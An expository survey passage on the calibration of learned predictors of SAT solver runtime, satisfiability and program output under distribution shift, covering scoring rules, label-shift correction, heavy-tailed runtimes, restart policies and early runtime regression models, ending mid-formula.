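# Calibration of learned predictors of runtime, satisfiability and program output under distribution shift

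## What it means for a prediction about a computation to be calibrated

A prediction about a computation is an estimate, made before running it, of something that running it would reveal. Researchers have mainly trained models to predict how long a solver will run (a solver is a program that searches for the answer to a hard combinatorial problem), whether a logical formula has a solution, and what a program will output. Many of these models attach a probability or an interval to the estimate. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if a model gives each of a thousand formulas an 80% chance of having a solution, and about 800 of them have one, the model is calibrated at that level.

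Predicting a result instead of computing it makes sense when the computation would take a lot of time or other resources. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) lists several uses for runtime predictions, including picking the solver that will probably be fastest on a given input, tuning a solver's parameters and generating hard test problems. Its models use numerical features that a short program extracts from the input, usually far faster than a solver could solve it. A predicted program output can likewise replace an execution that would be slow, unsafe or endless, provided someone knows when to trust the prediction. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could use reliable confidence scores in a related task, judging code written by a language model. They could accept high-confidence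 code after a light review, read medium-confidence code closely and discard the rest.

### Formulas, families and runtimes

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. "a and not b" is satisfiable because it is true when a is true and b is false, while "a and not a" is unsatisfiable. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one may not be, since 100 variables allow about 10^30 assignments and every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Many scheduling, planning and verification problems translate into SAT, so people have spent decades working on solvers. These solvers succeed on some enormous formulas but stall on some small ones. Hutter and colleagues note extreme variation in runtime even among inputs of the same size.

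An instance is one input, such as a formula, and an instance family is a set of instances from one source or generator. The standard artificial family is random 3-SAT, whose generator joins random clauses with "and", each clause being an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Nearly all such formulas are satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none are when there are many. The hard ones cluster around the threshold in between. Formulas from applications are quite different. The SAT competition instances in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) come from scheduling, cryptography and hardware equivalence checking, among other sources, and have from a few hundred to 50 million variables. *Global Benchmark Database* (Iser and Jabs, 2024) describes a database of more than 100,000 instances of SAT and two related optimisation problems,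 which can store a family label for each instance next to its known result.

Families also differ in their base rate, the share of formulas that are satisfiable. *The VLSAT-3 Benchmark Suite* (Bouvier, 2021) presents twelve families of 100 SMT formulas each, deliberately chosen so that every formula is satisfiable in six families and unsatisfiable in the other six. (SMT extends SAT with data types such as integers and bit vectors.) A predictor that could recognise which family a formula came from would score perfectly on this suite, but that ability would not help it on a new family.

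Many solvers make random choices, for instance to break ties between variables, and a number called the seed determines them. With a different seed, the same solver can take ten or a hundred times as long on the same formula. The runtime distribution of a solver on an instance gives, for every time t, the probability that a run with a random seed finishes by t. A deterministic solver has only one runtime per instance. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, measured such distributions by running each solver 100 times per instance with different seeds.

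The mean of this distribution is a poor substitute for the whole distribution. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, take a solver whose mean runtime and standard deviation are both 100 seconds and ask how long to wait for a 99% chance of an answer. If the distribution is exponential, 460 seconds is enough. Someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation has to allow 1,100 seconds to guarantee that chance, and someone who knows only the mean has to allow 10,000. Pooling instances can also mislead. For a local search solver on random 3-SAT, Hoos and Stützle found that each formula's distribution was close to exponential, which means that the time already spent doesn't help predict the time remaining, and that restarting a run gains nothing. Averaged over 100 formulas, the same data appeared to show that it was best to restart at about 750 steps, even though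 no individual formula had a best time to restart.

### Randomness and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing. A person might say fifty-fifty both to whether a coin will land heads or tails and to whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but only the second question has an answer they could look up.

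A formula is either satisfiable or not, so a predicted probability of 0.8 reflects only what the predictor's features leave undetermined. The same is true of predictions about a deterministic program's output. For runtime, a wide predicted distribution may reflect real variation across random seeds, the model's uncertainty about the runtime distribution for that formula, or both. More training data can reduce only the model's uncertainty. A tester with a single run per instance cannot tell the two sources apart.

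Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* that a probability about a fixed mathematical answer is meaningful, because probability theory covers missing information as well as chance. In their example, numerical integration, a program evaluates a curve at finitely many points, estimates the area beneath it and attaches an error bar. A method that assumes a very smooth curve gave error bars that tracked the true error fairly well on a smooth test function, but the same method's error bars were much too narrow on a rougher one. Calibration is a property of a predictor over a distribution of instances, so it can change when the distribution does.

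### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier outputs a class and a confidence, and it is perfectly calibrated if

P(the class is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where the probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. For satisfiability there are two numbers that one could check in this way: the probability of the answer "satisfiable", and the confidence in whichever answer the classifier prefers. A formula with a 0.2 probability of being satisfiable gets a confidence of 0.8 in "unsatisfiable". The choice looks like bookkeeping, and matters a good deal later in this section.

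A predictor can be calibrated without being useful. If half the formulas in a family are satisfiable, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are satisfiable. Suppose another predictor outputs 0.8 for half of the formulas and 0.2 for the rest, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are satisfiable. It is also calibrated, but it is sharper because its probabilities are further from the base rate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) treats calibration and sharpness as the key aspects of a probabilistic forecast and recommends scores that assess them together.

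The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for satisfiable and 0 for unsatisfiable. Lower scores are better. The constant predictor scores 0.5² = 0.25. The sharper one scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the constant predictor gets 0.69 and the sharper one 0.50. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A probability of 0.99 on the wrong answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log penalty of 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty stays below 1, while the log penalty doubles to 9.2. The log score also works for predicted runtimes, where the density at the observed runtime replaces the probability.

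Both scores are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out: a predictor gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is there whatever anyone states, and (p − q)² is the price of stating something else.

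Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Guo and colleagues group predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 100 formulas, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 26 of the 40 (65%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

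ECE is easy to interpret, but Spiess and colleagues point out that a predictor that always states the base rate has an ECE near zero. They prefer to report the Brier score together with a skill score, the fraction by which a predictor improves on the Brier score of the constant base-rate forecast. The sharper predictor above has a skill of (0.25 − 0.16)/0.25 = 0.36. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service takes 0.05 as its minimum for a good forecast. Opposite errors in different families can also cancel out in ECE. If a classifier always states 0.8 and is right 95% of the time on random formulas and 65% of the time on hardware formulas, its ECE is zero on a test set with equal numbers of both. Assessing calibration on new families therefore requires computing ECE separately for each family.

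Predictors are often badly calibrated even without a change of family. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was considerably more confident than it was accurate, while a small older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of single-line code completions and found that only 52% passed their tests when the model's average probability per token exceeded 90%. A language model's confidence can be taken from this average or from verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes in its answer. Standard repairs refit the confidences on held-out examples with known answers. Guo and colleagues state that the repairs they study assume the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution.

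### Intervals and abstentions

A model may predict a runtime with an interval instead of a probability, such as 20 to 400 seconds at the 90% level. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such intervals. If 180 of 200 observed runtimes are inside theirs, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. Interval width measures sharpness, which matters because an interval from zero to infinity covers every runtime but is uninformative. A censored run, which was stopped before it finished, gives only a lower bound on the runtime, so a run cut off at 300 seconds doesn't show whether the full runtime would have been within 20 to 400 seconds.

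Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over all instances, from conditional coverage, which holds for (almost) every possible input. For example, 90% prediction intervals might contain the true value for 99 of 100 instances from an easy family and 81 of 100 from a hard one. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%, but a user who has only hard instances gets 81%. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out examples, guarantees only marginal coverage in its basic form, and only when the new instances resemble the held-out ones.

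In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention an old form of it, classification with a reject option, which dates from 1970. When a SAT classifier abstains, the natural fallback is to run the solver. With a threshold of 0.8 on the 100 formulas from the ECE example, the classifier answers 60 and gets 12 wrong. Its error rate is 20%, although its stated confidence of 0.9 implies 10%. Suppose running the solver has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer has a loss of 10. Answering is then better than running the solver only when the chance of error is below 10%. At the stated confidence the two options would be equally good, but at the actual error rate each answer has an average loss of 2, twice the loss of running the solver.

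Rescaling every confidence by the same increasing function would not change the order of the formulas or which 60 to answer, but it would change whether answering them seemed worthwhile. A predictor can therefore rank instances well on a new family and still lead its user to the wrong decisions.

### Three ways for the distribution to change

Let X be the features a predictor receives and Y the outcome. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in the fitting data and their joint distribution when the predictor is used. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) reviews the main kinds.

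Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each outcome given the features, P(Y | X), stays fixed. An example is a runtime model fitted on formulas with 100 to 300 variables and then used on formulas with 600, with the same solver and machine. A predictor that matched P(Y | X) exactly would stay calibrated. Heiser and colleagues add that the calibration of an imperfect predictor can still get worse. Every fitted runtime model is wrong for some inputs, most likely those in the region where it had no training data.

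Under label shift, the outcomes become more or less common while P(X | Y), the distribution of features within each outcome, stays fixed. Experimenters produce it when they filter instances by their answers. Hoos and Stützle describe how people prepare test sets for local search solvers by generating random formulas and discarding the unsatisfiable ones with a complete solver, one that can also prove that no solution exists. Discarding a random 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas would raise the base rate of satisfiable formulas without changing the distribution of features within either class.

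The relation between features and outcome can change too. After a solver upgrade, the same formulas with the same features have different runtimes. A new language version can likewise change a program's output. For example, 7/2 evaluates to 3 in Python 2 and to 3.5 in Python 3. Heiser and colleagues regard such shifts as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

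The kind of shift depends partly on the features. A complete formula determines its own satisfiability, so if X were the whole formula and the predictor could use all of it, P(Y | X) would always be 0 or 1 and could never change. Real predictors use summaries of the formula, such as the number of clauses per variable. In random 3-SAT, a low ratio is strong evidence of a solution. But a formula with a thousand variables and very few clauses is still unsatisfiable if two of those clauses are "a" and "not a". In a family of formulas where contradictions are often confined to a few clauses, a low ratio is much weaker evidence of a solution.

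### Correcting for a new base rate

Miscalibration caused by label shift can be corrected exactly. The earlier classifier, which outputs 0.8 or 0.2, is calibrated on a family in which half the formulas are satisfiable. It outputs 0.8 for 80% of the satisfiable formulas and 20% of the unsatisfiable ones, so this output is four times as probable for a satisfiable formula as for an unsatisfiable one, a likelihood ratio of 4.

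In a new family only 10% of formulas are satisfiable, and the likelihoods are unchanged. The odds of satisfiability before looking at the formula are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. Heiser and colleagues give the same correction as a formula that multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of its new to its old base rate, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for satisfiable and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for unsatisfiable, and 0.16/0.52 is again about 0.31. The middle row of this table shows the same answer from counting 1,000 formulas.

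| Family of 1,000 formulas | Satisfiable formulas given 0.8 | Unsatisfiable formulas given 0.8 | Satisfiable share of all given 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, half satisfiable | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.80 |
| New, 10% satisfiable, same likelihoods | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.31 |
| New, half satisfiable, changed likelihoods | 160 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.62 |

Some common measures would not detect this failure. In the family with 10% satisfiable formulas, the answer the classifier rates more likely is still correct 80% of the time, always with confidence 0.8, so an ECE computed on that answer is still zero. The Brier score also stays at 0.16. But always predicting 0.1 would score 0.09 in this family, so the classifier's skill has dropped from 0.36 to −0.78. An ECE computed on the probability of "satisfiable" also reveals the problem, at about 0.26. The correction lowers the Brier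 score to 0.075.

The remedy needs the new base rate, which the user may not know. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it without knowing which of the new formulas are satisfiable. Under label shift, the classifier still predicts 0.8 for 80% of satisfiable formulas and 20% of unsatisfiable ones. If it predicts 0.8 for 26% of the formulas in the new family, then 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.26, and the base rate r is 0.1. Heiser and colleagues also found that their own adjustments often still reduce the loss when they start from an approximate class distribution, depending on the size of the shift and the quality of the approximation.

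All this assumes that the likelihoods stay the same, and there is little reason to expect that between families of formulas. Lipton and colleagues use the example of medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, so an epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. With formulas, the causation is reversed, because a formula's structure determines whether it is satisfiable. A new family will usually bring new structure within both classes, except when formulas are deliberately filtered or a generator fixes the answer first and builds the formula around it.

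The last row of the table shows this case. Half of this family is satisfiable, as in the familiar one, but the classifier now gives 0.8 to only 32% of the satisfiable formulas. Its outputs have the same distribution as in the middle row, with 26% of formulas at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2. The estimate of Lipton and colleagues would return a base rate of 10%, and the correction would turn 0.8 into 0.31 where the right value is 0.62. The Brier score would rise from 0.30 to 0.41, so the user would have done better to leave the probabilities alone. The user cannot distinguish the two cases from unlabelled formulas, and Lipton and colleagues say that the task is impossible without assumptions about what has changed. Somebody has to run the solver on formulas from the new family to get known answers.

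## Restart policies and the first learned runtime models, 1993 to 2009

An early use of knowledge about runtimes was deciding when to stop a run of a randomized solver and restart with a new seed. The decision depends on how likely the current run is to finish soon and how likely a new one is to do so. Researchers first estimated both probabilities from measured runtime distributions. From 2001, they also tried to predict whether a run would finish soon from its first steps.

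### Heavy tails

A backtracking solver sets variables one at a time, and when it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries something else. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran a randomized version of such a solver 10,000 times on one partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square (a grid in which each symbol must occur once in every row and column). Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% exceeded a million.

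A runtime T has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2.

Under this law, waiting ten times as long divides the chance that a run is still unfinished by only 10^α. If α is 1 or less, the mean runtime is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated α for eight combinations of solver and problem and got values from 0.10 to 0.67. The actual mean is finite because a backtracking solver eventually exhausts its search space, but for large problems this takes so long that the power law describes all the runtimes anyone can measure. In one experiment, the average runtime did not stabilize as more runs were added.

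Their explanation is that many problems have a few critical variables that largely determine the rest. A solver that sets these well at the start finishes almost immediately. One that sets them badly may explore an exponentially large part of the search space that contains no solution, and restarting with a new seed lets it choose again. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails, however, on unsolvable instances or when they used local search on a planning problem. *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998) also reports a blocks-world planning problem without a heavy tail, where randomization and restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

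### The cost of a fixed cutoff

Let F(t) be the probability that a run with a new seed finishes by time t, and suppose the solver restarts whenever a run reaches the cutoff c. For any t below c, the run is still going with probability 1 − F(t), so its expected length is the integral of 1 − F(t) from 0 to c. With probability 1 − F(c) it fails, and the solver is back where it started, with the same expected time ahead of it. The expected total time E(c) therefore satisfies

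E(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − F(t)) dt + (1 − F(c)) · E(c),

which gives

E(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − F(t)) dt / F(c).

If runtimes are exponential, with F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), the integral equals F(c)/λ and every cutoff gives an expected total runtime of 1/λ. This is why restarts did not help the local search runs of Hoos and Stützle. With a heavy tail, the cutoff matters. For example, if P(T > t) = 1/√t for t ≥ 1, the mean runtime without restarts is infinite, while a cutoff of 3 gives an expected total of 5.8, a cutoff of 100 gives 21 and a cutoff of 10,000 gives 201. The restarted search has no heavy tail for any of these cutoffs, because the chance that k runs in a row all fail is (1 − F(c))^k, which shrinks exponentially in k.

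Cutoffs can also be too short. On a planning problem about moving packages by truck and plane, the best cutoff Gomes, Selman and Kautz tried was 16 backtracks. Only 0.9% of runs succeeded at that cutoff, but the problem took a mean of 1,861 backtracks across all runs needed to solve it. The mean was 147,816 with a cutoff of 4 and 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000. For scheduling a 16-team tournament, the best cutoff they tried was 50,000, roughly 3,000 times as large.

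Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, settled what one can do in two extreme cases. If the user knows F exactly, the best strategy is to restart at the one cutoff that minimizes E(c). If the user knows nothing about F, there is a universal sequence of run lengths that is never too far from this optimum:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

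In the universal restart sequence, each time two runs of a given length have finished, the next run is twice as long. The sequence's expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best cutoff's, and no other universal sequence can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The factor is logarithmic because the sequence divides its time equally among run lengths, and the number of lengths grows only logarithmically with the total time. For example, the first seven runs include four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length takes 4 units in total. The division is equal again each time a run of a new length finishes. In practice, Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often converged too slowly. They based their cutoffs on measured runtime distributions, using 10,000 runs where possible, and suggested trial and error for problems too hard to measure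 that way.

### Carrying a cutoff to a new family

Suppose a solver's run on a familiar family of instances ends after 1 second with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes 1,000 seconds. With a restart after every second, the solver takes 1/0.5 = 2 seconds on average, compared with about 500 without restarts. On a new family, the chance of finishing in 1 second is only 0.01, but the other runs take 10 seconds. With the same cutoff, the solver now takes 1/0.01 = 100 seconds on average, compared with about 10 without restarts.

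| Strategy | Familiar family, mean seconds | New family, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 500.5 | 9.9 |
| Restart after 1 s | 2 | 100 |
| Restart after 10 s | 11 | 9.9 |
| Universal sequence, in units of 1 s | 2.2 | 61 |

The universal sequence loses very little time on the familiar family and limits the slowdown on the new one, though it is still six times slower there than running without restarts. A cutoff of 10 seconds does well on both, but nobody would pick it from the old data alone, because it is more than five times slower there than the best cutoff.

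The example also shows how large a calibration error can be before it changes the decision. If the short runs take 1 second with probability p and the long ones take L seconds, restarting after 1 second takes less time on average than running to the end whenever p is above 1/(L − 1). On the familiar family that threshold is about 0.001, so an estimate of 0.5 could be hundreds of times too high and still lead to the right decision. On the new family the threshold is 0.11. An error that was harmless before the shift can therefore lead to the wrong decision after it, even if the error hasn't grown.

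A restart cutoff can fail even without distribution shift if the user chooses it for a pool of dissimilar instances. In *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search*, Wu and van Beek (2007) construct a set of instances of increasing difficulty. A run on the easiest takes 1 step with probability p, a run on the next takes 10 steps with probability p, and so on by factors of ten, while all other runs take longer than any of these. The best cutoff for the pooled distribution is 1 step. Using it on each instance in turn solves the easiest and then runs forever on the second, because no run on that instance can finish in 1 step. Wu and van Beek call this catastrophic failure and point out that universal sequences avoid it because their runs keep getting longer. The cutoff fails even though the user knows the pooled distribution perfectly, because that distribution is accurate only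 on average over the set. Similarly, a 90% interval can have the right marginal coverage and still fail on a hard family.

### Predicting a run from its first thousand choices

Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, trained models to predict from a solver's early behavior whether a run would be short or long. Their instances were complete 34-by-34 Latin squares with some cells erased, so a solution always existed. They used two solvers, one written specially for these squares and Satz-Rand, a randomized general SAT solver that received the squares as formulas.

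The models used data from the first 1,000 choice points of each run, where the solver picks a value by its own rule of thumb rather than because the constraints force it. For the special solver, Horvitz and colleagues recorded 18 quantities at each choice point, including the number of backtracks, the depth of the search and how evenly the empty cells were spread over rows and columns. They summarized these by their first, last, lowest, highest and average values and by how fast they changed, which gave 135 variables in total. They labeled a run "short" if it finished before the median time for its data set and "long" otherwise, and left out runs that ended during the observation period.

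A Bayesian learning procedure built a decision tree from these data. Each leaf corresponds to a pattern of observations and gives the probability that a run matching that pattern will be short. Horvitz and colleagues trained on 4,000 runs and tested on 1,000 in each of the two experiments with the special solver. The baseline was a marginal model, which ignores the observations and always gives the share of short runs in the training data as the probability. The log scores in this table have the opposite sign from the original, so lower is better, as in the earlier definition.

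| Runs used | Accuracy, learned / baseline | Log score, learned / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Special solver, one square, many seeds | 0.963 / 0.489 | 0.134 / 0.693 |
| Special solver, many squares | 0.715 / 0.539 | 0.562 / 0.690 |
| Satz-Rand, one square, many seeds | 0.603 / 0.517 | 0.651 / 0.693 |
| Satz-Rand, many squares | 0.715 / 0.526 | 0.557 / 0.692 |

Horvitz and colleagues did not compare the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, but their log scores offer some indirect evidence of calibration because the log score penalizes overconfidence. A forecaster who stated 0.963 for its preferred label on every run, and was right that often, would score 0.158. The learned model scored better, at 0.134. The learned models in the other rows also scored better than the corresponding constant forecasts (a constant 0.715 would score 0.598, and a constant 0.603 would score 0.672). Gross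 overconfidence on these test runs is therefore unlikely, although there could still be milder miscalibration, offset by sharper predictions on some runs.

These experiments provide little evidence about new families. In the one-square experiments, training and test runs differed only in their seeds. In the others, the squares were different but came from the same generator with the same settings. Horvitz and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of ten more squares, with an average accuracy of 0.812. The ten trees differed in structure and in the variables they used, though some variables recurred. It remained unknown whether a tree for one square would work on another. Horvitz and colleagues considered generalization within and across problem classes important, and attributed the small scale of their studies to the time needed to collect data, about a day for 1,000 runs on their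 hardware.

They also sketched a restart policy. The solver runs for O steps, and the model then predicts whether the run will finish within L steps in total. If the model predicts it won't, the solver restarts at once. Otherwise, it continues up to L. For the single square with the best model, they estimated an expected solution time of 27,000 steps, compared with 38,000 for the best fixed cutoff.

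The advantage depends on the model's accuracy A, which they assume is the same for short and long runs. If L is the median and hardly any runs end within the first O steps, their upper bound on the expected time simplifies to (O + L)/A. If the figure of 27,000 comes from this bound at an accuracy of 0.963, the advantage over the fixed cutoff would disappear if accuracy fell to about 0.68. That accuracy is still far better than guessing, and better than the 0.603 that Satz-Rand's model achieved on its own training square. So a model could remain informative on a new family and still make the solver slower than a fixed cutoff would.

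### Between full and zero knowledge

Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Restart Policies*, observed that real users are rarely in either of the situations that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman had analysed. A user may know the runtime distributions of several kinds of instance without knowing which kind the present one is. The best policy then depends on whether each restart brings a new draw from the mixture. Suppose runs take either 10 or 100 steps, with equal probability. If each run is an independent draw, restarting after 10 steps is best and takes 20 steps on average. If instead every run on a given instance takes the same number of steps, the pooled probabilities are unchanged, but a cutoff below 100 may never solve the instance.

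Kautz and colleagues worked out the independent case. Let early observations sort runs into groups, where group i has a share dᵢ of all runs, a runtime distribution Fᵢ and its own cutoff cᵢ. The fixed-cutoff formula then becomes

E(c₁, ..., cₙ) = Σ dᵢ ∫₀^cᵢ (1 − Fᵢ(t)) dt / Σ dᵢ Fᵢ(cᵢ).

The cutoffs that minimize the whole expression generally differ from those that would be best for each group alone, because continuing an unpromising run takes time that the solver could spend on a new run, which may fall into a better group. Restarting an unpromising run immediately after the observation is often best.

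This formula treats the distributions Fᵢ as exact, but Kautz and colleagues knew that their models were imperfect classifiers. They therefore ran the training data back through each decision tree and recorded the actual runtimes of the runs that reached each leaf. In one tree, 93 short runs and 11 long ones reached the leftmost leaf. This was a simple form of recalibration, since it replaced the models' predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. However, the frequencies came from the same data used to build the tree, so they may have been somewhat optimistic even for the same family, and they weren't guaranteed to hold for another.

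The experiments ran both solvers on Latin squares, and only Satz-Rand on graph colouring and package delivery. In the last two domains, half the instances were satisfiable. Each domain had its own model, trained on 2,500 runs, each on a different instance, and tested on 2,500 new runs. For Latin squares with Satz-Rand, the training and test sets had 5,000 runs each. The table gives the expected number of choice points on the test data.

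| Policy | Squares, special solver | Squares, Satz-Rand | Graph colouring | Package delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs by leaf, long runs restarted at once | 3,295 | 8,962 | 9,499 | 5,099 |
| Best single cutoff, no observations | 6,534 | 12,551 | 13,894 | 6,402 |
| Separate best cutoff for each predicted group | 17,617 | 12,055 | 14,669 | 6,962 |
| Universal sequence | 12,804 | 29,320 | 38,623 | 17,359 |

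In the table Kautz and colleagues give, their best policy is the fastest in every column, but by less than they report. They summarize the improvement over the best single cutoff as about 40% to 65%, while the table shows the time falling by 20% to 50%. They also describe the universal sequence as about six times slower than their best policy, while the table gives ratios between 3.3 and 4.1.

The policy in the third row classifies each run as short or long and then applies the cutoff that would be best if all runs belonged to that group. In three of the four domains this was slower than ignoring the observations, and for the special solver it was 2.7 times slower. The better policies used the same kind of tree, so the decision rule was the main problem. Predictions became much more accurate when the observation period grew from 10 choice points to 100, but 10 gave the fastest policies because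 every run has to spend time under observation.

As in the earlier study, Kautz and colleagues did not directly test whether the proportion of short runs in each leaf was the same in the test data as in the training data. Nor did they try a model from one domain on another. Wu and van Beek also object that the experiments drew a new instance at every restart. This suits someone who wants to solve any instance, or as many as possible, but most people need an answer for the instance they have. A policy that gives up on unpromising runs may look fast partly because it abandons hard instances. Kautz and colleagues were still working on restarts that keep the same instance.

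### Choosing a whole restart strategy

By 2009, when Haim and Walsh published *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques*, leading SAT solvers learned a new clause from each contradiction and kept it after a restart. Later runs therefore benefited from earlier ones and were no longer independent, so the guarantee for the universal sequence did not directly apply. Experiments had also found no restart strategy that was best on all benchmark families.

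Haim and Walsh's system, LMPick, chooses among nine strategies for the solver TiniSat. Some have a fixed cutoff, some follow the universal sequence in different units, and others lengthen their runs geometrically. The solver first works for 2,100 conflicts (contradictions reached during search), with a restart after the first 100, while LMPick collects features of the formula and of the search. A logistic regression then estimates the probability p that the formula is satisfiable. For each strategy, one linear regression predicts the runtime on the assumption that the formula is satisfiable and another on the assumption that it isn't. LMPick picks the strategy with the smallest value of

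p · (predicted time if satisfiable) + (1 − p) · (predicted time if unsatisfiable).

Here the value of the probability matters, as well as which side of 0.5 it falls on. Suppose strategy A is predicted to take 100 seconds if the formula is satisfiable and 1,000 if not, and strategy B 400 and 500. A is better only if p, the probability that the formula is satisfiable, is above 0.625. With p = 0.8, the weighted times are 280 seconds for A and 420 for B, so LMPick chooses A. If the right probability on a new family is 0.31, as in the earlier label-shift example, the weighted times are about 720 and 470, and A is the wrong choice even though the runtime models are good.

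The test used 2,145 formulas from four families: software verification, hardware verification, attacks on a stream cipher and random 3-SAT. Haim and Walsh shuffled each family and divided it into ten parts, so the models for a test formula had always been trained on other formulas from the same family. With a limit of 90 minutes per formula, LMPick solved 1,929. The best single strategies solved 1,911, and picking a strategy at random would have solved about 1,862 on average.

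Haim and Walsh report the satisfiability classifier's accuracy, which ranged from 89% to 99.8% depending on the family of formulas, but not whether its probabilities matched observed frequencies. Accuracy was highest on the cipher formulas, perhaps because the satisfiable ones came from attacks with 35 guesses and the unsatisfiable ones from attacks with 40. A classifier could label nearly all of them correctly by recognizing the number of guesses, but this would not help on cipher formulas where that number did not predict satisfiability.

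They did measure the effect of classification errors in one case. On the unsatisfiable software verification formulas, where the classifier was right 84% of the time, LMPick solved 221 of 237. When they replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct classifications, it solved 224. One fixed strategy, the universal sequence in units of 512 conflicts, solved 226, so the runtime predictions must account for some of the gap between LMPick and that strategy.

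LMPick did worse on satisfiable cipher formulas, even though its classifier was near-perfect. It solved 72 of 139, while the best single strategy solved 88. For many of these formulas, only a few of the nine strategies finished within the time limit, so choosing the third or fourth best often left the formula unsolved. In the verification families, most strategies solved most of the satisfiable formulas, so a similar mistake usually only made the solution slower.

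## Runtime regression and ensemble variance, 2002 to 2015

LMPick's regressions estimated how many seconds each restart strategy would need. They were empirical performance models, which predict an algorithm's runtime from features of the instance. Some of these models also give a variance, a measure of how far off the prediction is likely to be.

### From auctions to SATzilla

Hutter and colleagues trace runtime regression back to the mid-1990s, when researchers in parallel computing and AI planning used it to choose between algorithms. In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham applied it to combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer must find the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. They tried several kinds of regression and chose a fairly simple one, ridge regression on the logarithm of the runtime. Only the features were specific to auctions,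 so the method carried over to SAT. It led to SATzilla, which predicts how long each of several solvers would take on a formula and then runs the one with the lowest prediction.

According to Hutter and colleagues, ridge regression tended to predict runtime only to within about a factor of ten, but this was enough for SATzilla to win five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* quotes SATzilla's builders as saying that more sophisticated methods took more computation and had not improved the predictions enough.

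Runtime predictions can be good enough for choosing a solver but too inaccurate for setting a time limit. If SATzilla's estimates for a new family of instances were ten times too low for every solver, it would still choose the same solvers. But someone who used those estimates to decide whether an hour was enough to solve an instance would often be wrong.

### Features and ridge regression

To build a model, researchers run the solver on a few hundred or a few thousand instances and record each runtime along with the instance's features. Hutter and colleagues use 138 features for SAT. Some describe the formula itself, such as the number of variables and clauses. Others come from probes, for example two-second runs of a solver. Twelve record how long the other features took to compute, so they depend on the computer as well as the formula.

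The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the runtime in seconds, because runtimes can range over six orders of magnitude. An error of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten. If each row of the matrix X holds one instance's features and y holds the log runtimes, ridge regression computes the weights

w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹ Xᵀy
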